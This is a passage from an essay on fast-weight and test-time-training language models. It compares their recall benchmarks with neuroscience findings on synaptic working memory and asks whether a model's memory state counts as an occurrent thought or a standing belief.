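The lack of overlap between keys and queries is also less damaging than it looks. If we added one more number to every vector, 0 for keys and 5 for queries, the two groups would be completely separate on a plot. But every dot product between a key and a query would stay the same, so a linear memory would match them equally well. An inner model with several layers might respond unpredictably to unfamiliar queries, but a plot can't show whether it does.

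In Liu and colleagues' formula, the weight on each stored vector is the dot product of a processed key and a processed query. This is a similarity score, although they describe the layer as mixing features rather than retrieving by similarity. An additive matrix that returns Anna's address is also linear attention, so showing that a layer is linear attention doesn't rule out that it is a memory.

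The formula doesn't guarantee that a trained model uses those scores to find particular items. Tang and colleagues tested this by hiding a piece of information in a longer text and asking for it. Their 1.45-billion-parameter TTT model, with a linear state and the dot-product loss, found it 89 percent of the time in texts of about 1,000 tokens, 50 percent at 4,000 and 18 percent at 8,000, twice its training length. A transformer of the same size found it 92 percent of the time at 8,000. The TTT model can evidently retrieve a specific item from its state, but much less reliably as the text gets longer.

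## What trained language models keep in the state, and for how long

Needle-in-a-haystack tests are a common way to check whether a model has kept a fact from a long text. The tester plants a value, such as a number, in the text along with a key, and the model later has to return the value when given the key. Tang and colleagues tested their TTT model this way. The answer must come from the recurrent state, or from attention if the model has any.

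### One fact in a long text

Yang and colleagues ran three such tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, each of which they had trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The easiest test hides a pass-key in repetitive filler, another hides a number in real essays, and the hardest hides a long random string in essays. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models without attention layers.

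| Planted fact and length of text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key in filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Random string in essays, 2,000 tokens | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Random string in essays, 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet has no forgetting factor, so it retains a pass-key hidden in filler text almost perfectly at twice its training length, because the filler gives it little else to store. When a number is hidden in essays, DeltaNet keeps adding new associations without being able to clear old ones, and it loses the number among them. Mamba2 decays everything in its state, so it loses the pass-key even when there is little else to store. Gated DeltaNet does well in both settings at first, but its score for the number in essays falls from 92.2 percent at 4,000 tokens to 29.6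 percent at 8,000.

How long a fact stays in the state therefore depends a lot on the text that follows it. A DeltaNet would probably keep Anna's address for longer if the next thirty pages were blank forms than if they were a novel.

### Facts that change

These tests give each key only one value, so they don't show whether a trained model replaces an outdated fact, as the delta rule should allow. A direct test would say on page one that Anna lives in Rome and on page ten that she lives in Lisbon, then ask where she lives now and count how often the model answers "Rome". It would also need a second model with the same design except for an additive rule, to show whether the delta rule caused any improvement.

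One existing test does nearly the opposite. The model is given several values for a single key and must return all of them, so a memory that always replaced the old value would fail. Behrouz and colleagues report in *Nested Learning* that Titans scored 24.6 percent on this test at 4,000 tokens, compared with 37.5 percent for a transformer. Titans did about as badly on a test with several different keys, scoring 26.4 percent to the transformer's 79.4, so its trouble seems to be with holding several planted facts at once rather than with replacing old values.

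### Titans and millions of tokens

In *Titans*, Behrouz and colleagues claim that their models can use contexts of more than 2 million tokens, but their needle-in-a-haystack tests go up to 16,000. They trained models of 170 to 760 million parameters on 15 or 30 billion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000. When a number was hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens, the Titans memory without attention found it 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for DeltaNet and 4.4 percent for a TTT model. The three Titans versions with attention scored between 96 and 99 percent.

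*Nested Learning*, a later paper by the same lead author, reports a similar score for the attention-free Titans on the number, 75.4 percent. For a random string in 16,000 tokens, however, it reports only 21.2 percent, compared with 80.6 percent in *Titans*. The two papers label this test differently, so it may not be the same one, although DeltaNet's scores in *Titans* are close to those that Yang and colleagues report for random strings. The training data also differed. Di Nepi and colleagues built an independent version, but their tests can't explain the difference because they used sequences of at most 512 items.

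The claim about millions of tokens rests on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed to answer each question through very long documents. Some of its questions are about characters who move from place to place, so they are relevant to Anna's case, but an overall score doesn't show how often a model gave an outdated location. After fine-tuning (extra training on the task), Titans beat much larger models, including GPT-4. In *Nested Learning*, though, the fine-tuned Titans kept up with the best small models only to about 1 million tokens, and then its performance dropped quickly. Hope, a new model that combines a modified Titans with the Continuum Memory System, still did well at 10 million.

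Behrouz and colleagues add that all the small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning. They explain that fine-tuning adjusts the slower parts of the model so that the fast memory manages its limited space properly. Most of a BABILong document is irrelevant to the question, and a model that has learned to recognise the relevant sentences can write those to its state and little else. The result then measures how long a few facts survive while the model reads text it has learned to ignore. Keeping those facts across 10 million tokens is an achievement for a state of fixed size, but it doesn't mean that the state contains 10 million tokens' worth of information.

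### Good prediction and poor recall

Tandon and colleagues tested their end-to-end method, TTT-E2E, on models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. Training began with web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens and ended with books in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, or about 250 pages. They compared the method with a transformer whose attention covers the whole text. TTT-E2E predicted the next token slightly better than the transformer at every context length, while Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, each combined with windowed attention, fell further behind the transformer as the context grew.

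That lead comes mostly from the early tokens in a text, and some of it is unrelated to memory, because it already exists in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the transformer's weights have to suit every position in a long text, while their model's weights only have to suit the current stretch, because later updates will adapt them.

There is better evidence that the updates store something useful. In a model with 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.825 with the updates effectively switched off and 2.805 with them on. Tandon and colleagues treat differences of 0.001 as too small to be significant, and this one is 20 times larger. The amount of storage also mattered. When they updated only one or three of the model's 24 layers, the model fell behind full attention as texts got longer, but it kept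 pace when they updated six or twelve.

The same method did very badly at retrieving a planted fact. The table gives the percentage of pass-keys that each 3-billion-parameter model found. Every model except the full-attention one has an 8,000-token attention window, and the second column shows how much of the text that window covers.

| Length of text | Share inside the window | Full attention | Window only | Gated DeltaNet with window | TTT-E2E |
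|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100 | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 99 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The last three columns are almost the same as the share of the text inside the window, as we'd expect if the pass-key can be anywhere in the text and the models find it only when the window covers it. The updated weights seem to have contributed nothing to this task. If a document mentioned Anna's address once, on page one, and nothing later depended on it, TTT-E2E would probably have lost it by page twenty.

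A model can predict a book very well while keeping hardly any of its incidental details, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If failing to recall a number adds 10 to the loss on one token in a text of 100,000, the average rises by 0.0001, a tenth of the difference that Tandon and colleagues consider negligible. By contrast, picking up the subject, the style and the names of the main characters slightly improves the prediction of thousands of tokens.

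Tandon and colleagues intended TTT-E2E to behave roughly this way. In their view, it compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant, such as the planted string. They compare it to a person who may remember an intuition for the subject from their first machine learning lecture, but not the lecturer's first word.

If they are right, the state is more like a general familiarity with the text than a list of statements from it. But neither the needle test nor average loss measures recall of facts that matter to the rest of the text. A needle is irrelevant to its surroundings by design, and average loss can improve just because the model has adapted to the genre. If Anna's move to Rome drives the plot of a novel, many later sentences depend on it, and the updates might well preserve it.

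The poor recall may also come more from the training than from fast weights. Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet, which uses no attention, found the pass-key in about 92 percent of texts of 8,000 tokens, so a matrix can hold one. In Tandon and colleagues' version, the attention window covered every full sequence during the main phase of training, so attention could always find isolated facts and the recurrent layers had little need to store them. The later training on long books used only 5 percent as many tokens as the first phase, and predicting the text of an ordinary book seldom requires recalling a random string from a hundred pages back.

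Models without attention show a milder form of the same split. Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 16.42 on Wikipedia text for Gated DeltaNet and 18.53 for a transformer of the same size and training, where lower is better. But on six tasks that require finding information in real texts of up to 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6 percent and the transformer 37.0 percent. The gap was widest on FDA, a task that involves extracting details from documents, where Gated DeltaNet scored 23.7 percent and the transformer 52.2 percent. Gated DeltaNet did slightly better than the transformer on trivia questions, 60.0 percent to 58.3 percent, perhaps because a model can answer some of them from what it learned in training.

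*Nested Learning* reports a similar pattern for Hope. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope's perplexity was 14.39, compared with 17.92 for a transformer, but it scored 41.9 percent on the FDA recall test and the transformer scored 67.3 percent. Perplexity depends heavily on the slow weights, so a low value doesn't by itself show that the state holds much. The recall scores are a better measure of the state, and they suggest that it holds a useful but incomplete record even of a short text.

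### Learning one thing after another

A store of knowledge should also keep its existing contents when new material arrives. Behrouz and colleagues tested this by modifying Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters so that their MLP blocks updated at different intervals. They then trained the modified models on another 15 billion tokens to adapt them to the change.

In one set of experiments, the models had to sort short texts into categories that were introduced in stages, while still recognising the earlier ones. The texts were requests to a digital assistant (150 categories), questions from bank customers (77) and summaries of Wikipedia articles (70). One baseline was a Llama model with the same additional training but ordinary MLP blocks, so it could learn the categories only from its context. Another baseline protected the weights that mattered most for earlier categories,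 and a third used a separate learner outside the model. The modified models were the most accurate on all three datasets.

In the other experiment, the models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the input and translate phrases from them into English. When the models learned each language separately, the modified ones matched or beat an ordinary model learning in context. When the models had to learn one language after the other before being tested on both, the ordinary model's scores fell to roughly what it could do from its original training. The modified models lost less as Behrouz and colleagues added memory levels, and the model with three extra levels came close to the ordinary model's scores from the separate tests.

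Behrouz and colleagues call the ordinary model's failure catastrophic forgetting, but that term, which means that new training destroys old knowledge, may not be quite right. If the material on the first language still fitted in the model's context, its keys and values were still in the cache, and the model failed to use them. The modified models' result is good evidence that slowly updated blocks can protect earlier material from later material. It is less clear that the different update speeds are responsible, because adding levels may also increase the number of weights that can store something.

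The experiment also covered only a short span, since the models were tested after learning two languages in succession. It doesn't show whether they would retain Manchu after learning many other subjects, or after a reset.

### Delta-rule layers in released models

Most of the models described so far were built for research, but delta-rule layers are also used in publicly available models. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next were both released with open weights in 2025. Their developers report that both use three delta-rule layers for every layer of full attention, though later models may use a different ratio. Tandon and colleagues name Kimi Linear as a large-scale test of Gated DeltaNet. It uses a variant of Gated DeltaNet with a separate forgetting factor for each dimension of the key.

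This mixture makes it hard to tell whether the fast weights hold what such a model remembers. A correct answer about where Anna lives may have come from the full-attention layers, which still have the key and value for every token. In Yang and colleagues' hybrids, adding attention over a window of 2,000 tokens raised the average on the six retrieval tasks from 30.6 percent to 39.0 or 40.1 percent, depending on the design. The texts in those tasks fit within the window, so attention could reach every token.

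Another approach is to add fast weights to an existing model. Feng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, and report better results on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, changed what the model writes to its fast weights. Their target is the same layer's vector at the next position, transformed by a trained matrix, instead of a mixture of nearby tokens' embeddings.

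They tested four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on RULER, a collection of tests that includes needle tasks. Scores averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens were 2.9 to 4.1 points higher than those of the released models. On questions about long real documents, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gained 5.6 points and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained 3.7. The earlier in-place method, trained with the same data and computation, did not outperform the released models on RULER, so its benefits may depend on the training set-up.

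The fast weights in these models seem to help the model use its existing memory more than they serve as memory themselves. The models keep full attention, so the fast weights can't be supplying information that would otherwise be lost. Ouyang and colleagues argue that long-context models often have the evidence available but fail to use it, and their procedure supports this interpretation. The model reads the prompt, fits one change to each adapted matrix, and then writes its answer with the changed matrices. To save time on long prompts, it uses at most the last 8,192 tokens for the fit. With a 32,000-token prompt, the change therefore can't record the first three quarters, except for any information from them that the later vectors already contain.

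### After the document ends

Ouyang and colleagues restore the original matrix after each test item, a reset like those in the earlier designs. Resetting can also affect the choice of training data. Developers often pack several short documents into one sequence to train efficiently, but the fast weights then have to be reset at each document boundary. Tandon and colleagues found that these resets slowed their system down, so they left out every document shorter than 8,000 tokens.

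An operator could also save the state instead of discarding it. The model could then continue a conversation about Anna when the user returns a month later. Or the operator could save the state after the model has read a long set of instructions, and start a thousand conversations from copies of it. This saves the computation of rereading the text, but the state is the same as rereading would produce, so the model gains no extra knowledge.

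Combining what a model stored in two conversations is harder. Suppose both mention that Anna lives in Rome, and each leaves a delta-rule matrix that returns (3, 1) for her key. Their sum returns (6, 2), the same error the additive rule makes when a fact is repeated. Each matrix depends on the state its updates started from, so an operator can't simply add them together.

In TTT-E2E and the in-place methods, an operator could make the contents permanent just by skipping the step that restores the MLP weights. A standard DeltaNet starts its matrix at zero for each sequence, so it would need a nonzero starting matrix and slow weights trained to work with it.

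None of the language-model experiments described so far involved copying a state from one user's conversation into another's or merging a state permanently into the slow weights. Both are possible in principle, but these experiments give no evidence about how well either would work or how much of the model's earlier knowledge would survive repeated merging.

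## Memory without ongoing activity in the brain

The idea that activations hold current thoughts and weights hold standing beliefs fits a familiar picture of the brain, in which firing neurons carry what someone has in mind at the moment and the synapses between neurons hold what the person knows. Working memory, the ability to keep and use information for a few seconds, is a good test of this picture. If you read that Anna lives in Rome and then glance at a clock, you might remember "Rome" because some neurons keep firing, or because a brief change in the synapses preserves the information after the firing stops.

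### Neurons that keep firing

*Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024) describes persistent firing as the dominant model of working memory. In this model, neurons hold a memory by continuing to fire. In the 1970s, researchers found neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that stayed active while the animal remembered something, and later studies showed that many of them do so only for a particular item.

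A network can sustain such firing if neurons with similar preferences excite one another while broader inhibition stops the activity from spreading. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* summarises the evidence that the firing matters for behaviour. Errors are more likely on trials in which it is weak, and when a task has several levels of difficulty, performance rises and falls with it. These are correlations, but there is also more direct evidence. Shutting down small parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex severely impairs spatial working memory, as Panichello and colleagues note. (This doesn't rule out storage in synapses, because synapses can only affect behaviour through neurons that fire.)

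Motor preparation can't fully explain the persistent firing. Critics have objected that the firing may have little to do with memory, since a monkey that will have to look left in two seconds can prepare the eye movement. *Contributions of narrow- and broad-spiking prefrontal and parietal neurons* used tasks in which the remembered stimulus didn't determine the response, and neurons still fired persistently and selectively for the stimulus.

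### A trace of calcium

In 2008, Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed that synapses can hold an item in memory while the neurons that represent it are quiet. When a neuron fires, calcium enters the terminals from which it releases neurotransmitter to other neurons. Until the calcium clears, the next spike is more likely to release transmitter. This effect, called facilitation, can last up to several seconds. Firing also uses up transmitter, which weakens the synapse until the supply recovers.

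*The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory* describes the model with two variables for each sending neuron. One is u, the probability of release, and the other is x, the fraction of transmitter available. If r is the neuron's firing rate, then

du/dt = −u/τ₁ + U(1 − u)r

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ₂ − uxr

Each spike uses up a fraction u of the available transmitter, which recovers with time constant τ₂. Each spike also moves u a fraction U of the way to 1, and u then decays with time constant τ₁. The memory depends on τ₁ being much longer than τ₂.

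For example, with illustrative values of U = 0.2, τ₁ = 1.5 seconds and τ₂ = 0.2 seconds, a quick burst of ten spikes raises u from 0 to about 0.89. After a second of silence, the transmitter has almost completely recovered, but u is still about 0.46. One more spike raises it to 0.57, whereas the same spike in a neuron that hadn't fired would raise it only to 0.2. The spike therefore has nearly three times the effect in the first neuron, even though both neurons were silent just beforehand. After five seconds of silence, the same comparison would give 0.23 and 0.2, so the trace would be almost gone.

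Neurons that represent the same item are already connected to one another, and these connections are temporarily stronger for a recently used item. If an input then reaches all the neurons equally, the neurons for that item excite one another more than neurons in other groups do, and their pattern of firing returns. The firing also lets in more calcium, so occasional reactivation could keep the item in memory for longer than a single trace lasts.

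The theory doesn't require neurons to stay silent. Taher, Torcini and Olmi (2020), in *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory*, found that facilitation and depletion together can support working memory through either reactivation or persistent firing. Mongillo and Tsodyks have since added augmentation, a synaptic change that builds up and decays more slowly, to explain how people remember the order and timing of items. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* points out that this model is conceptual and doesn't rest on specific recordings. The model makes the testable prediction that disrupting augmentation should damage memory for order and timing but spare memory for the items themselves.

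This kind of memory is stored in the connections, but it is much smaller than a fast-weight matrix. Because u belongs to the sending neuron, a network of 100 neurons has only 100 values of u, although it may have 10,000 connections. Facilitation multiplies each column of an existing weight matrix by one number. It can mark "Rome" as recently used, but it can't link Anna to Rome unless suitable connections between them already exist. So a memory can be stored in synapses and still have only the capacity of a vector.

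### Pinging the brain

A silent trace is hard to detect because most instruments measure activity. One solution is to send in a neutral signal and measure the response. This also works on a fast-weight matrix. If a matrix has stored (3, 1), the value for Rome, at Anna's key (1, 0), then the unrelated query (0.6, 0.8) returns (1.8, 0.6). If it has stored (0, 2) for Lisbon instead, the same query returns (0, 1.2). Someone who could see only the outputs could work out which city the matrix held.

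*'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex* describes such a result in monkeys, in which the same neutral stimulus evoked different patterns of activity depending on what the animal was remembering. *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (Wolff, Ding and colleagues, 2015) adapted the idea for people and compared it to echolocation. Participants remembered the orientation of a striped pattern while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In half of the trials, a high-contrast stimulus irrelevant to the task appeared while they were remembering.

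Later experiments applied this method, known as pinging, to items outside the focus of attention. Participants attended to one remembered item and kept another for later use. *Pinging the brain with visual impulses* recounts the original finding that researchers could decode the attended item from the raw EEG voltage but not reliably decode the unattended one. After a neutral flash, they could decode the unattended item too. The flash did not reveal an item if a cue had told participants they could discard it. Many researchers concluded that the brain had kept the unattended item in a silent synaptic trace.

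*Pinging the brain with visual impulses* reaches the opposite conclusion, that these memories were "electrically active, not activity-silent". Failing to decode an item doesn't show that the brain has stopped representing it in activity. Scalp electrodes pick up the summed signals of very large numbers of neurons, so a weak or scattered pattern may not show up in the voltage. A flash could then make an already active memory easier to detect, rather than reawakening a silent one.

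The calcium theory also doesn't easily explain why discarded items should vanish. Calcium clears at its own rate, and a cue that makes an item irrelevant has no obvious way to speed this up. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* reports a different result from a later, pre-registered experiment. Participants saw two colours one after the other in the centre of the screen, and a cue then told them which one would be tested. After the flash, researchers could decode the colours from the EEG, and the effect wasn't limited to the cued colour. This is closer to what a passive trace would produce, since such a trace persists whether or not the item is still needed.

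The silent trace may instead be an ordinary long-term memory of the trial, which the brain forms immediately and retrieves when needed. Designers of working-memory tasks try to prevent this by reusing similar items, so that memories of earlier trials interfere with the memory of the current one, but this may not always work.

The brain seems to treat a remembered item differently when it is in use than when it is held in reserve. Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, had 50 people hold two items in memory and switch priority between them. The item they had selected for the next decision was visible in spontaneous brain activity during the delay. The strength of this active state also varied with moment-to-moment changes in how well they weighed the evidence.

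### Gaps in the firing

Panichello and colleagues avoided the limits of scalp recordings by using probes that recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys. A cue flashed for 50 milliseconds at one of eight locations. The monkey had to remember the location for about a second and a half, then look at it. At each moment, a classifier used the neurons' firing rates to distinguish the cued location from the opposite one.

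Averaged over trials, the classifier did better than chance throughout the delay, as the persistent-firing model predicts. On single trials, however, it could identify the cue's location only intermittently. Periods in which it could ("On" states) lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and periods in which it could not ("Off" states) lasted 146 milliseconds. The lapses occurred across the local population at the same time. When the researchers used half of the neurons to label the states, the cue's location explained 8.2 percent of the variation in the other half's firing rates during On states and 0.7 percent during Off states. In Off states, firing rates fell to their spontaneous level.

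The researchers then looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, a sign of a possible synaptic connection. Which pairs showed this pattern depended on the location the monkey was remembering. This was clear in the Off states, when firing rates carried almost no information. Pairs in which both neurons had responded to a cue showed the pattern for that same cue 2.5 times more often than expected by chance. The synaptic theory predicts this because the cue should strengthen connections among the neurons it excites.

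The experiment is good evidence against continuous firing in this population, but the gaps were not strictly "silent". Neurons at their spontaneous level still fired several times a second, and the researchers needed those spikes to detect the connections. Because they also had to pool many trials, the result doesn't show that the connections preserved the location through any particular gap. Another part of the brain could have kept firing during the gaps. The population's On or Off state when the monkey had to respond also predicted the monkey's accuracy and speed, so firing seems to matter for using the memory, even if the brain can store the memory without it. The relative roles of firing and connections may differ in tasks that require more manipulation of the remembered information.

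Irie and Gershman cite this study and a 2025 article by Spaak and Wolff on rapid changes in connectivity when they suggest interpreting fast weights as rapid changes to synapses. In Radboud University's *How the brain briefly remembers*, Spaak describes a new project to test the idea with recordings from rats and from patients with implanted electrodes. He expects that remembering a six would, within a split second, form a different pattern of connections from remembering an eight. But he calls this "still a hypothesis" for working memory and says the mechanism behind such fast changes is unknown.

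### Receptors as fast weights

Irie and Gershman propose a mechanism that they describe as speculative. Many neurons excite others by releasing glutamate, which acts on two types of receptor in the receiving neuron. AMPA receptors have the main influence on how fast that neuron fires, while NMDA receptors let in the calcium that triggers changes to the synapse. In the proposal, the strength of the AMPA receptors at each synapse is one entry of the matrix W. The sending neuron's firing rate is the key, which also serves as the query, and the calcium level in the receiving neuron is the value. If the synapse changes in proportion to the product of that firing rate and calcium level, the result is the additive rule.

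This calcium is in the receiving neuron, whereas in Mongillo and colleagues' theory it is in the sending one. Because the change now depends on both neurons, each connection can change separately, as the entries of a fast-weight matrix do. AMPA receptors can change within seconds, which is fast enough in principle for working memory. NMDA receptors usually change more slowly, so in this scheme they act as the slow weights that determine the value.

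The delta rule also requires comparing the value with what the synapses already return. Irie and Gershman suggest that recent activity could set a calcium threshold above which a synapse strengthens and below which it weakens. Forgetting factors are easier to match to biology, because synaptic changes fade as molecules break down and drift away. The hippocampus may offer a closer parallel to separate keys and values. In one type of plasticity there, activity in one region would supply the keys and input from another would supply the values, and the synaptic change doesn't depend on whether the receiving neuron fires.

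The likeness is weakest outside the update itself. No known process in the brain trains keys, values and queries as the outer loop does. Irie and Gershman suggest comparing the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime. The comparison fits the ability to learn, but a language model's slow weights also contain facts, such as the capital of France, that people learn within their lifetimes.

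A computer applies the delta rule to every entry of the matrix almost exactly, whereas synapses are noisy and change only if signals arrive within a certain time window. Irie and Gershman list both the noise and the time window as missing from current models. A matrix entry can also change from positive to negative, but an excitatory synapse doesn't turn into an inhibitory one.

The brain also has no equivalent of the abrupt reset at the end of a document. Synaptic changes fade gradually, but some last because calcium can trigger the production of proteins that make short-term changes long-term. Someone who reads about Anna's move may therefore still remember it a week later, with no sharp point at which the temporary trace became lasting.

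### In memory, active or in awareness

If the synaptic theory is right, "Rome" can stay in your working memory while you look at the clock, even though no firing rate represents it. You could still use the information a moment later, which is what psychologists normally test for when they measure short-term memory. Information could therefore be held in short-term memory without being active.

Philosophers could disagree about whether "Rome" was occurrent during the silence. On Bartlett's view that occurrent states are active states, it would seem to stop being occurrent when the firing stopped and become occurrent again when the firing returned. Someone who counts everything in working memory as occurrent would say it had been occurrent all along. For those who take occurrent states to be conscious, the answer depends on whether you were still aware of Rome. Allen, Baddeley and Hitch, in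 *Awareness as the heart of working memory*, reinterpret one component of their influential model as a buffer for awareness, so psychologists may also disagree about whether an item outside awareness is fully in working memory.

Even "active" is open to interpretation. One could call extra calcium in a synapse a kind of activity, because it changes how the network would respond to its next input. But a synapse that has stored a fact for twenty years also affects how the network would respond, so by that definition long-term memories would be active too. More recordings may show exactly what neurons and synapses do while someone remembers Rome, but we can't learn from them which of these states philosophers mean by "occurrent".

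## Whether the state is an occurrent thought or a standing belief

An engineer can stop a fast-weight model at any token, copy its state and erase it, which nobody can do to a person's mind. We can follow one item, Anna's address, through four cases. In the first, on page forty, the question about Anna produces a query that matches her key, and the layer returns the value for Rome. In the second, on page twenty, that value is in the matrix but no query resembles its key. In the third, the engineer saves the state on page twenty and switches the machine off overnight. In the fourth, the document has ended and the reset has returned the matrix to its starting value.

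### Active now and encoded in activations

The model computed the matrix from this document, so by origin the matrix consists of activations both when the model is reading page twenty and when it is reading page forty. But the address affects the output only on page forty.

Suppose the matrix stores where two people live. It holds Rome, (3, 1), at Anna's key, (1, 0), and Lisbon, (0, 2), at Boris's key, (0, 1), so its rows are (3, 0) and (1, 2). A query with Boris's key returns (0, 2). Anna's numbers, 3 and 1, take part in this multiplication, but the query multiplies them by zero. If Anna had lived in Lisbon too, the rows would be (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the query would still return (0, 2). In a real model the keys overlap a little, so content stored at other keys usually has a small effect on the result.

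Chalmers defines occurrent attitudes, roughly, as those that are active at a given time. It is a further claim that activations encode them, since this concerns where a network's active states are found. The definition and the further claim give different answers on page twenty, and the definition should take priority. They also disagree in the opposite direction when someone asks which country Anna lives in. To answer, the model needs the slow weights that link Rome to Italy, so those weights are in use at that moment even though they are not activations.

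Every query multiplies the whole matrix, and a forgetting factor rewrites every entry at every token, but this doesn't show that the whole matrix is an occurrent thought. The most common kind of computer memory chip also rewrites all its contents many times a second, whether or not any program is using them. Every token passes through the slow weights too, so by the same standard the model's knowledge of the capital of France would be an occurrent thought even while it processed a document on an unrelated subject.

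Even when the model retrieves the address on page forty, "occurrent" suits the reading it gets from the matrix better than the matrix itself. Later layers use the reading for the current token, while the address stays in the matrix, where another query could find it ten pages later.

### The same problem in a transformer

The same is true of a transformer's key-value cache, which also contains Anna's address on page twenty without using it. The softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, but if Anna's key scores 12 points below the best match, her value gets about six millionths of the best item's weight. So anyone who equates thoughts with activations already had to explain why a transformer would be thinking about every word of a long document at once.

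All four cases arise for a transformer, because an engineer can save its cache to disk or clear it. But the cache keeps its entries separate, which matters for accounts of belief that require each belief to be a separate state.

### Stable patterns and superposed weights

O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, proposed that conscious experience consists of stable patterns of activation in the brain's neural networks. When a network receives an input, its units influence one another until their activity settles into a pattern that other networks can respond to. O'Brien and Opie call the content of such a pattern explicit, because the pattern is a distinct object with one content. The connection weights also store content, but each weight contributes to every pattern the network can produce, so the stored contents are superposed. They are only "potentially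 explicit" and unconscious until an input brings one of them out.

This account classifies content by how the network encodes it, so it doesn't matter that a fast-weight matrix originated as activations. The matrix holds many contents at once and a query brings one of them out, so Anna's address is potentially explicit on page twenty. On page forty, the reading is the best candidate for an explicit representation. It may not qualify, though, because the layer computes it in a single multiplication without any settling. (The theory is also about networks made of neurons, so it doesn't imply that a computer chip with a stable pattern is conscious.)

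O'Brien and Opie also hold that all the information stored in a network's weights is causally active whenever the network responds to an input, so one might argue that unread content is occurrent after all. But the query about Boris returned the same vector wherever Anna lived. Although every number in a matrix is used in every reading, a stored association doesn't affect readings at other keys when the keys are at right angles. O'Brien and Opie's claim is more plausible for networks with several layers, where changing one weight can affect many outputs.

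Commentators on the paper doubted that explicit coding is what separates conscious from unconscious states. Velmans (1999) argued that unconscious representations can also be explicit, in the sense of being well formed and having effects. Phaf (1999) thought stable states might be necessary for consciousness but were not sufficient. If either is right, a model's reading could be explicit and in use without being conscious. It could still be occurrent on Bartlett's view, which requires only that a state be active.

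### Whether one matrix can hold separate beliefs

Superposed storage is a more serious problem for the claim that the matrix contains beliefs at all. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) write in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that people ordinarily treat beliefs as separate states with their own meanings, which a person can gain or lose one at a time. People also assume that someone can use one belief in an inference without using another. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

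Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, and no identifiable part of the second one held the extra statement. They also saw no sense in asking whether the stored information about dogs' fur played a part when the network judged a statement about fish. They didn't claim that human memory works like this, but they concluded that if it does, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them.

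They also considered whether a belief is the pattern of activation that a statement produces in the hidden units. They rejected this because people have many beliefs at once and keep them for years, while a network has only one such pattern at a time, which lasts only while it processes the relevant input. A fast-weight matrix largely avoids this objection because it holds many associations at once and keeps them through pages of text that don't use them.

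Ramsey and colleagues' main argument is harder to avoid, but it depends on a condition we can check. They concede that a hidden system of separate storage would seriously undermine their case. They discuss a comparison with a word processor that scatters parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone who knew enough about the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest intact.

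The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2) passes this test. Writing zero at Anna's key gives rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), which erases her address and leaves Boris's unchanged. If Boris's key is instead (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with Anna's, a matrix with rows (3, −2.25) and (1, 1.75) returns both addresses exactly. Writing zero at Anna's key now changes Boris's address from (0, 2) to (−1.8, 1.4). But an engineer who knows both keys can replace the matrix with one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2.5), which returns (0, 0) for Anna and still returns (0, 2) for Boris.

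The same method works for any number of associations, as long as no key is a linear combination of the others. A 100-by-100 matrix can therefore hold up to 100 separately erasable associations, even though every entry may contribute to all of them. With more than 100, some keys must be combinations of others, and erasing one association can force a change in another. Associations are harder to erase separately from a state with two layers, because its output is not a sum of contributions from its stored pairs. Ramsey and colleagues' argument applies to such a state almost unchanged.

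Even the small matrix doesn't record which pairs the model wrote, as the earlier comparison with a list showed. We can only read what it returns for Anna's key and change that without changing what it returns for Boris's. The two count as separate beliefs if beliefs only have to be able to change independently, but not if each has to be a distinct object in the head.

### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour

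A dispositional account of belief does not require finding an object that corresponds to the belief. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) gives the example of Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. Joe is disposed to say so, to look there when he wants a beer, to be surprised if the fridge is empty, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Having the belief means fitting this pattern well enough, and no single disposition is essential.

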